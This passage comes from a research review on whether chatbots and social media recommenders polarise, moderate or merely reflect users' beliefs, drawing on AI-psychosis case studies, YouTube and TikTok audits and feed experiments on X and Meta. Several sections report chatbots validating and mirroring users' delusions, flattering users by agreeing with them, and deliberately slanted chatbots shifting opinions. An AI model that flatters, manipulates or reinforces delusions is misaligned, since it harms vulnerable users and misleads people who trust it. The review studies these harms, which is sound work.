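| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
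| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Not all of these changes differ significantly from those among people who used the neutral chatbot. The difference is clear for education in both parties, for veterans among Democrats, and for public safety among Republicans.

About 54% of participants with a slanted chatbot recognized the slant, but there was no sign that recognizing it protected them from its influence. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, and their slanted chatbots were far more partisan than publicly available ones. They also write that people whose chatbot shared their politics shifted even more strongly, but this is hard to reconcile with their own budget results.

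None of the three views easily explains the experiment's results. People moved towards the chatbot's slant after a few messages, so it did more than supply content for beliefs they already held. The researchers had chosen that slant in advance, so the change did not come from a feedback loop amplifying people's own leanings. The slanted chatbots did bring some people closer to their opponents, but not because the chatbots were accurate.

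### The case that users bring their beliefs with them

Psychiatrists have long known that delusions incorporate the technology of the day. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler recall James Tilly Matthews, whose case was published in 1810 and who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. They argue that culture supplies the content of delusions while their form stays much the same, so a person who might once have feared the air loom now fears, or falls in love with, a chatbot. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, points out that patients often believe the radio or television is talking to them, yet nobody reasonably concludes that broadcasting causes psychosis.

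If chatbots could easily make healthy people psychotic, hospitals should also be seeing many more cases. Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news reports, but it never came. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a Tennessee medical centre since December 2022. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot had apparently aggravated existing symptoms in 18 of them, and it had set off symptoms in only three previously healthy people.

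The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had written about AI. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who used chatbots for ordinary things such as recipes. Chatbots may do the most harm early in an illness, or people who are becoming ill may turn to them. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes it as equally plausible that vulnerable people are drawn to intensive use, which then makes their condition worse.

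*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose history provides some evidence for each side. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional taking prescription stimulants, had slept very little when she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but also told her she was "at the edge of something". Within hours she was in hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. Three months later, after another stretch of poor sleep, the delusion came back. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and it had done little to encourage her.

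Pierre and colleagues say the patient's second episode supports the possibility that chatbots are "more coincidental than causal" when they merely reinforce existing delusions, but they do not conclude this about her. They judged from the chat logs before her first admission that the chatbot had clearly helped the delusion form, unlike a television or radio that a patient merely has beliefs about.

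Torous accepts that chatbots are a harder case than television, because a television cannot answer the person who thinks it is speaking to them. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) argue that a chatbot may help build a delusion by mirroring the user's language, inventing personal details and validating the result. A user's predisposition does not rule out the chatbot as a cause. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, the psychiatrist Keith Sakata compares chatbots to cigarettes, which cause lung cancer in some smokers and not in others.

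### Choosing what to hear

The idea that users bring their beliefs with them also applies to healthy people, through selective exposure, which means choosing material that fits what one already thinks. On this view, one-sided chats mostly reflect one-sided questions, and a user who gets what he asked for has not been changed by it. Something similar may be true of social media. Williams (2025) argues in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* that social media has revealed and normalized popular beliefs more than it has manipulated opinion. This position is close to the selective exposure view, and it is consistent with Williams's view that chatbots moderate users.

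The early search experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao gives the idea some support, since people asked a neutral chatbot rather one-sided questions and their attitudes did not change. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, though, about 81% of first questions on the obscure issues asked what the issue was. These users were not looking for agreement, but the slanted answers still changed their views. Selective exposure may explain more about familiar subjects, where people know which answer they want.

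This view is harder to reconcile with evidence that the chatbot's behaviour helps to predict what users write next, as in the chat logs involving delusions that Mehta and colleagues modelled. Its defenders could reply that a worsening illness explains the pattern. On this account, the user's message reflects his state of mind, the chatbot mirrors the message, and his next message is worse because the illness has advanced. Controlling for his earlier messages addresses this only to the extent that they reveal his state of mind. Mehta and colleagues add that an encouraging reply does not by itself prove harm, since contradicting a delusion often fails too.

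Random assignment avoids this problem because it makes the groups of users alike on average before they start. Users' leanings therefore cannot explain the jump in one-sided questions that Sharma, Liao and Xiao saw when the chatbot agreed with their opinions.

### Questions that divide the three views

1. Do recommender systems lead users to more extreme content than they would choose themselves? The contrast between divisive feeds and moderating chatbots depends on it, and audits of YouTube have tried to separate the algorithm's part from the user's.
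2. Do algorithmic feeds change political opinions? If people keep their opinions when researchers change their feeds, the idea that media mostly reveal existing beliefs gains ground.
3. Can agreement alone mislead a rational user? Those who fear amplification think it can. A user who knows that the chatbot flatters everyone might simply discount what it tells her.
4. What does one conversation do to a user's views? Amplification predicts that a default chatbot makes them more extreme or more certain, the moderating view predicts movement towards a common position, and the view that users bring their beliefs predicts little change beyond what a control group shows.
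5. Does bias build up within a long conversation, and would it have grown as much without the chatbot's replies?
6. Do any effects last over weeks of use, and does memory make replies more agreeable? An effect that fades by the next morning would trouble the amplification and moderating views alike.
7. Do user choice and training push chatbots towards agreement? The moderating view needs accuracy to win customers. If people prefer the chatbot that takes their side, competition will work against it.

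## Whether recommender systems lead users to more extreme content

People who warn about chatbots often draw on an older story about YouTube, in which someone watches an ordinary political video, follows the site's suggestions and ends up watching conspiracy theorists. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) quote the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote that YouTube's recommender "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Researchers have tested this story in several ways and found the least support for the claim that the recommender leads users to ever more extreme videos.

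### When interest runs away

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) worked out mathematically when a recommender's feedback loop can shift a user's interests without limit. In their model, a number describes the user's interest in each item, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. An item can be a single video or a whole category. The recommender shows her a few items, she clicks on some of them, and the recommender updates its estimates of her interests, which are also changing. Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it can move arbitrarily far from where it started.

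In the simplest version, the recommender shows one item over and over, and after each showing

new interest = (1 + g) × old interest + b

Here g measures how strongly an interest reinforces itself, and b is a constant push. If g is between −2 and 0, the interest settles at −b/g wherever it started. With g = −0.05 and b = 0.1, it settles at 2. If g is above 0, the interest grows exponentially. With g = 0.05 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to about 11.5 after fifty showings and about 130 after a hundred, and a dislike deepens at the same rate.

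People respond less regularly than that, so Jiang and colleagues also proved two results for interests that move partly at random. An interest will eventually move arbitrarily far if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. This condition is very mild, since even an interest that drifts at random meets it, and the interest may later return to moderate levels. For the interest to move away permanently, the size of each step must also be limited, and once the interest is strong in either direction, the average step must make it more extreme by at least some fixed amount. Someone who tires of cookery videos after watching a hundred would not meet this last requirement, because their interest stops growing.

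In this model, the recommender mainly affects how quickly interests degenerate. Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100 for 5,000 rounds. Interests degenerated under all five, most slowly when the choice was random and fastest when the recommender picked the items whose appeal grew quickest. Adding a little noise to a recommender with perfect information about the user's current interests sped up degeneration, because it led to the selection of items whose appeal had more room to grow. Larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration. The best remedies were constant random exploration and a pool of new items that grew at least in proportion to time, which allowed the recommender to limit how often it showed each item.

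YouTube and TikTok have plenty of new videos, but if the relevant item is a category, such as far-right commentary, another new video of the same kind does nothing to slow degeneration. The model also represents only the strength of an interest, so a user whose interest in sourdough videos grows without limit counts as degenerate too.

### Four meanings of escalation

Audits, which record what a recommender shows under controlled conditions, have tested at least four claims about recommendations. For someone who watches mainstream conservative news, recommendations are congenial if they also lean conservative, and narrower if they cover a shrinking range of content. They are more extreme if they are further from the political center than the videos she was already watching. Researchers class them as problematic if they come from channels on lists of conspiratorial, extremist or similar material.

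If a conservative user's feed contained only mild conservative news, it would be narrow and match her views, but it would not be extreme. If it instead contained recipes, football highlights and a single QAnon video, the recommendation of that video would be problematic, but the feed would still be varied.

### A hundred thousand automated accounts

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used by far the most accounts of any YouTube audit. Its 100,000 accounts were "sock puppets", automated browsers that imitate users. Each watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds apiece. The researchers scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) by looking at who had tweeted them and which well-known partisans those people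 followed. After a sock puppet had watched its videos, the researchers recorded its homepage, started it on a randomly chosen video and had it accept the "up next" recommendation twenty times in a row.

The homepage recommendations clearly tended to match the sock puppets' politics. The top recommendation was very right for 65.5% of the very-right sock puppets and very left for 58.0% of the very-left ones, but about 16% of the very-left sock puppets got a right-leaning video as their top recommendation.

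The results are less clear for successive up-next videos. For the very-right sock puppets, the share of very-right videos rose to 1.7 times its starting level at the first step, but by the twentieth it was only about 1.37 times that level. Haroon and colleagues describe this as an increase with continued viewing, but the share peaked immediately, probably because personalized recommendations had just replaced a random starting video. There was no lasting increase in very-left videos for the very-left sock puppets.

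Haroon and colleagues found almost no movement towards more extreme videos. Between the start and end of the trail, the average score went from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right sock puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones. But this is weaker evidence against escalation than it looks, because the averages cover only videos in the sock puppet's own category. For the very-right sock puppets, that means videos scoring between 0.6 and 1, so the average had little room to change. If YouTube had sent a moderately right-wing sock puppet on to very-right videos, the averages would not have shown it.

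Problematic channels rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. At least one appeared in the recommendations of 36.1% of all sock puppets and 32% of centrist ones. Not every such channel was extremist, because the list included categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" as well as white-identity groups and QAnon. Haroon and colleagues point out that their sock puppets accepted every up-next recommendation, which real users do not do.

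### What real viewers clicked on

Chen and colleagues studied real users instead. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations they saw, for a median of 133 days. The researchers recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed strong resentment towards women or racial minorities, then weighted the results to reflect the adult population. They distinguished extremist channels from "alternative" ones, which roughly correspond to anti-woke commentary.

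Over the whole period, 15.4% of participants saw at least one video from an alternative channel and 6.1% saw one from an extremist channel. Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos, and people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of the views of those videos. Hostile sexism, measured in an earlier survey in 2018, predicted who watched more of both kinds of video.

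The recommendations depended heavily on the video being watched. Beside extremist videos, 41.1% of recommendations were for other extremist videos, but such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news. To find out how often YouTube drew in people who had not sought out this material, Chen and colleagues applied four conditions, one after another, and counted the visits that met them.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
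|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

If only extremist videos are counted, the figures in the last row fall to 0.002% of visits and 1.0% of participants. Exposure to alternative or extremist channels did not increase with the length of a YouTube session. About half the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for example through links on other social media.

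Chen and colleagues call these figures lower bounds. The extension worked only in desktop versions of Chrome and Firefox, and the last condition leaves out anyone who had subscribed to one extremist channel and was now moving deeper into extremist content. It also leaves out people whom YouTube's recommendations had drawn in years earlier, because they might well have subscribed by 2020.

### Separating the recommender from the user

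Chen and colleagues could see what people chose to watch on YouTube, but not what they would have watched if they had followed its recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. From a large panel of American desktop users, they took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 93 from far-right viewers and 32 from centrists. For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the real person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation in the sidebar, one followed random recommendations from the sidebar, and one followed random recommendations from the homepage.

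The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched. The gap was small for centrists and widest for the heaviest far-right viewers, and the videos did not become more or less partisan over the 60 steps. Another experiment with far-left histories gave similar results. The researchers also had accounts with a far-right history switch to watching what a centrist watched. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

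This finding and Haroon and colleagues' finding that partisan accounts got mostly partisan recommendations can both be true, because the two studies made different comparisons. Suppose a man's viewing is 90% far-right and his recommendations are 60% far-right. His recommendations are far more partisan than a centrist's but milder than his own choices. In the calculation in the first section, they would have a k below 1 and would pull him towards the middle if he accepted them.

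Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between actual and recommended viewing as a measure of the user's own preference. That is reasonable for the 60 videos in question, but the user made those choices on YouTube with recommendations on the screen, perhaps after years of using the site. Earlier recommendations may have helped form the taste that later ones would have moderated.

Brown and colleagues (2026) used a different method to separate the effects of users' choices from those of the algorithm. In the autumn of 2020, they had 1,639 Americans log into their own YouTube accounts and start from one of 24 assigned videos. When participants clicked on what interested them, Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than the others. The difference disappeared when participants had to follow a fixed rule, such as always taking the second recommendation. This suggests that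 the difference came mainly from people's choices during the session.

Whether or not people could choose, the ideology of the current video strongly predicted the ideology of the next recommendations, and only the last two videos watched had much influence. Recommendations narrowed in range as people kept watching, but both Democrats and Republicans moved towards moderately conservative videos rather than opposite extremes, so Democrats moved away from their own side.

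The team's explanation for mild echo chambers changed between versions of the paper. An early version, *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2022), reported that the difference between users' recommendations grew the longer they followed the algorithm. The published version attributes mild echo chambers mainly to user behaviour. Both versions report that recommendations narrowed and moved towards moderately conservative content. The study used a short session and a convenience sample, so it could have missed a slower drift.

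Other studies differ on the direction of any political slant. Haroon and colleagues also found a pull to the right, even for sock puppets that had watched equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites a 2023 YouTube audit by the same team that found a slant to the left. The results may differ because the researchers scored videos differently or collected them at different times. Either way, a slant in the same direction for all users would not amplify each user's own leaning.

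### TikTok and YouTube Shorts

TikTok's "For You" feed plays one short video after another, so users choose less than on YouTube. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran 42 automated accounts on TikTok in the summer of 2024. Some were set up to favour gaming, some food and some both. Each account liked and rewatched every video that matched its interest and followed the creator. TikTok typically began to favour that interest within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. Over the roughly week-long run, gaming videos made up 67.4% of what the gaming accounts saw, and food videos 52.3% of what the food accounts saw.

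This is strong evidence of narrowing. Accounts that were shown more of what they liked also saw a smaller variety of hashtags, with a correlation of −0.92 among the gaming accounts. But the feed seems to have levelled off. After the initial rise, the next video was about gaming 68.4% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after an unrelated one, so the previous video made almost no difference. About a third of the feed remained unrelated to gaming. Baumann and colleagues did not test political videos, and gaming videos have no obvious extreme.

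Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) then studied contested subjects in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, running 68 TikTok accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. They gave most of the accounts a position on flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or American politics, along with an interest in cooking. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's position or interest, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked those that did. In the accounts that began by watching both cooking videos and videos on a contested subject, cooking videos soon filled almost the whole feed.

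Another group of accounts began with only the contested subject but still responded to cooking videos when these appeared. Over 15 days, the eight accounts assigned to each subject received these totals.

| Subject | Videos on the subject |
|---|---|
| American politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds for every subject except politics. Pecher and colleagues call this a neutralizing effect, but their accounts had responded positively to every cooking video they were shown, which may explain much of it. Someone with no interest in cooking might have had a different feed. The political accounts settled into a steady mix, with cooking making up about a quarter of the videos. They mostly saw videos from the side they had started on, and this did not change over time. The researchers recorded which side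 each video took but not how extreme it was, so they would not have detected a move from mild to radical videos on the same side.

Evidence about the direction of TikTok's political slant also conflicts. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul, 2025) reports 323 experiments in three states and attributes the skew mainly to videos attacking the other party. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four accounts that responded equally to both sides, and found that left-leaning videos dominated and their lead grew slightly over nine days. They suspect that events in the United States at the time may have contributed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date, so both results may be accurate for the periods they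 covered.

*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed recommendations on YouTube's short-video service, starting from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. After the first step, the recommendations lost most of their connection to the original subject and moved towards entertainment. This is nearly the opposite of leading users to more extreme content, although the cause may be a shortage of videos about the South China Sea to recommend.

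Results from automated accounts also depend on how strongly the accounts signal their interests. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan election videos did not get meaningfully political feeds. The accounts run by Baumann and by Pecher liked every matching video, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that real people's responses vary more. The feeds in those two audits therefore probably narrowed at close to the fastest rate an ordinary user would see.

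### How much of the escalation claim survives

These audits support a modest version of the claim. Recommenders quickly give people more of what they have been watching, and for someone with a one-sided history, much of that will match their views. They also occasionally recommend problematic channels to people who had not looked for them. But the audits do not show that YouTube typically leads people step by step to more extreme videos. If the heaviest partisans had followed YouTube's recommendations, they would probably have watched more moderate videos than the ones they chose.

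Rare events can still involve many people on a platform of this size. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put YouTube's active users in the United States at over 250 million. If 3% of them had the experience that Chen and colleagues counted, that would be 7.5 million people in about five months. The extrapolation is crude, and one such video may not change anyone, but it shows why people can worry even when the rate per visit is low.

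The claim that recommender systems lead users to more extreme content may have been truer before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender. The company said the changes cut the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos and harmful misinformation by 50%, and later reported a 70% drop for recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked these figures against viewing data. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* analysed 331,849 videos from the earlier period. Haroon and colleagues cite it as showing that many users migrated from moderate to extreme channels, but add that such studies cannot separate the algorithm's influence from users' own choices. Nobody can now run an experiment to separate the two for that period, because the old recommender no longer exists.

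The audits with automated accounts also leave out the user's half of the feedback loop. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, an interest grows without limit only if the user's taste keeps strengthening as she watches, but an automated account instructed to like far-right videos responds to the thousandth as it did to the first. Chen and colleagues and Brown and colleagues studied people whose tastes could change, but they measured what people saw and clicked on, not whether it changed their opinions. Testing that requires experiments in which researchers alter people's feeds and then ask them what they think.

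## Whether algorithmic feeds change political opinions

Most experiments that altered people's feeds found little or no change in their political opinions, but on X, switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions to the right on average.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a site built to work like YouTube. In the first three, participants started with an assigned video about gun control or the minimum wage. People who leaned one way on the issue started with a video from their own side, while moderates were assigned a side at random. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, the recommendations were split evenly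 between the two sides. For the rest, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average.

The researchers measured opinions a week before the session and again right after it, on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of participants moved one step on every five-point question in the index.

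The slanted recommendations had no significant effect on opinions in most groups, and none on affective polarization. They did shift opinions in two groups, both in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 further to the right than conservatives who got balanced ones. Among moderates who had started with a conservative video, the difference was 0.05 in the same direction.

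However, the two versions of the site led people to watch fairly similar videos. The slanted recommendations favored the side of the latest video, so a single choice from the other side reversed the slant. Someone choosing at random would have picked videos from the starting side about 62% of the time with slanted recommendations, compared with 50% with balanced ones. In practice, the slanted version raised the share of own-side videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, or at most half a video over four choices. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a modest slant has little effect in one sitting, but weaker evidence about a feed that is nearly all one-sided.

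The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment, in which participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The sequences that became more extreme had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the constant ones, even though almost 90% of participants said they had learned something. Moderates did respond to which side the videos took, so the videos could persuade people.

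Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects that take months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their system also based each video recommendation only on the latest video, not on the person's viewing history, so it left out much of the usual feedback loop.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on a real platform. X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed, which included posts by strangers, and a "Following" feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most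 of the time.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched in either direction with similar people who kept the same feed.

| After seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
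| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All four differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are. After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on looked much like those who had been using it all along.

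Gauthier and colleagues also combined the questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would take someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 55th. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

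Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party loyalties may take longer to shift than opinions about current issues.

### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effect persisted after it was turned off because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organizations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively. Suppose the algorithm shows a user posts by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she starts following him. His posts can then appear in either feed, so she will still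 see them if she turns the algorithm off.

The data fit this account. People who had switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. In the chronological feed they would have seen, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on that feed throughout. There was no such difference before the experiment. The exact figure is uncertain because it relies on the few hundred people who ran the extension at the end.

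This is a feedback loop, and the list of accounts a user follows stores its result. A chatbot has no such list, though its memory might serve a similar function.

However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The claim that its effect persists combines evidence from two groups. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts, and people who switched it off did not follow fewer. The first group, who had previously chosen the chronological feed, were somewhat older, better educated and heavier users of X than the second. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, may explain part of the difference between the effects of switching on and switching off.

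### A second look at Facebook and Instagram

The results from X offer a new explanation for a well-known null result. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers hypothesized that the switch would reduce both disagreement over issues and affective polarization.

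After the switch, people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Yet over three months, the switch did not significantly change either kind of polarization or other key political attitudes. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that this greatly reduced the political news they saw but did not change their political attitudes.

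Switching an algorithm off can reveal only effects that fade once it is gone, so these results don't establish what many readers concluded, that feed algorithms have little influence on politics. Meta's users had been on algorithmic feeds before the experiment began. If those feeds had already led them to follow certain accounts and adopt certain opinions, three months without the algorithm might change neither. Participants who switched off X's algorithm showed no change either. If that experiment hadn't also tested switching the algorithm on, it too would have looked like evidence that the algorithm had no effect.

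Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation fairly well, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving Facebook also removes everything else on it, so these experiments can't show that followed accounts were responsible.

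This explanation has not been tested on Meta's platforms. Nobody has switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who were not already using it, and the algorithm may never have had a political slant that could have a lasting effect. The X experiment does show that the 2020 null result cannot rule out an earlier effect.

All these experiments also miss any indirect effect algorithms may have on attitudes by changing what people choose to post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter's timeline, raises this possibility and notes that the Meta experiment could not capture it. If outrage earns attention, politicians and activists may produce more of it, and it will then reach people on chronological feeds too.

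### A shift to the right, not to both extremes

X's algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts both for Democrats (9.3%, compared with 5.4% on the chronological feed) and for Republicans and Independents (54.2%, compared with 52.4%). The feedback loop that people usually fear would instead make Democrats more liberal and Republicans more conservative. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) also found that X amplified right-leaning content for all types of user, and attributes this to a general tilt in the algorithm rather than to personalization.

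The average change in opinion therefore looks more like the influence of a politically slanted newspaper than an amplification of each user's own leaning. Any Democrats the algorithm persuaded would have become more moderate.

But personalization had some influence. For both groups, the algorithm promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. The change in opinion also seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and Independents. If so, the parties may have moved further apart even though Democrats barely shifted, which would count as polarization in the plain sense. Gauthier and colleagues call the evidence that Democrats responded differently suggestive, because their sample was too small to test this reliably.

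The results also apply to one platform at one time. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought Twitter but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and an algorithm with a different owner might favour the other side or neither. An algorithm that promoted both sides' activists equally could still polarise users, because people may be more willing to follow activists they already agree with.

### Hostile posts and dislike of the other party

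Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization, but a more targeted change to the same platform did affect it. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked 1,256 American users of X to install a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

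The extension left the feeds unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which cut exposure to them by 91%, and added hostile posts for another group, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). At the end, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than the controls, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17). Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings take about three years, or slightly more, to change by as much. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but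 this effect had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment, so it is unclear how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

The results of the two experiments on X can be reconciled. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile posts from people's view, whereas people on a chronological feed still see hostile posts from the accounts they follow. The difference between X's two feeds may have been too small, or too mixed, to affect people's feelings about the parties. The earlier study of Twitter's timeline found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets chosen by the algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. But participants answered questions about each tweet right after reading it, and their reactions may not last.

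In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts got no more than other political posts. An algorithm that rewards engagement might therefore spread hostility mainly by showing people more political posts. The researchers fixed the ranking rule themselves, so their experiment tested how a feed affects its users, but not how users' changed feelings affect the feed.

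### Echo chambers without a recommender

People can also end up in like-minded groups without a recommender. Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, simulated 100 users spread across 20 online groups. Each user held one of two fixed opinions. At each step, one user met ten randomly chosen members of their group and moved to another random group if too few of the ten agreed with them.

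The groups stayed mixed when users left only if none of the ten agreed with them, but became almost completely one-sided when users also left if just one agreed. In an evenly split group, the chance that none of the ten agrees is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that at most one does is 11 in 1,024, so users in the second case leave about eleven times as often. Each departure leaves those who share the departing user's opinion more outnumbered, which makes them more likely to leave too.

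Despite the title, these users do weakly prefer like-minded company, since they leave a group when almost nobody in it shares their opinion. But Törnberg argues that the groups end up far more uniform than anybody wanted. He adds that a filtering algorithm might even keep a group mixed by showing the minority enough content they agree with that they stay. He expects this sorting on group-based platforms such as Reddit and Telegram but not on X, where unfollowing someone mostly changes one's own feed. Because opinions in the model are fixed, it can explain how echo chambers form but not how they affect the people inside.

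Follower networks can also divide along political lines without a feed that promotes popular posts. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) had a language model play 500 users who could post, repost and follow one another. A simple recommender filled half of each user's timeline with popular posts by strangers, and about 92% of the resulting follower links were between users on the same political side. When the researchers replaced the popular posts with the newest ones, followers were spread more evenly across users, but the simulated users still followed their own side just as much.

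The results of such simulations depend on how researchers set them up. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that lengthening the feed from five posts to ten made simulated users interact more with their own group. A language model playing a Republican may also base its choice of whom to follow on party more consistently than real Republicans do.

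## Whether agreement alone can mislead a rational user

In mathematical models, agreement alone can badly mislead a rational user who believes the chatbot is impartial. A user who knows how the chatbot chooses its replies is much safer, though she may learn little from it. These results matter to the amplification view because they imply that a user can become sure of something false with a chatbot's help without being gullible or ill.

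### Counting agreement as evidence

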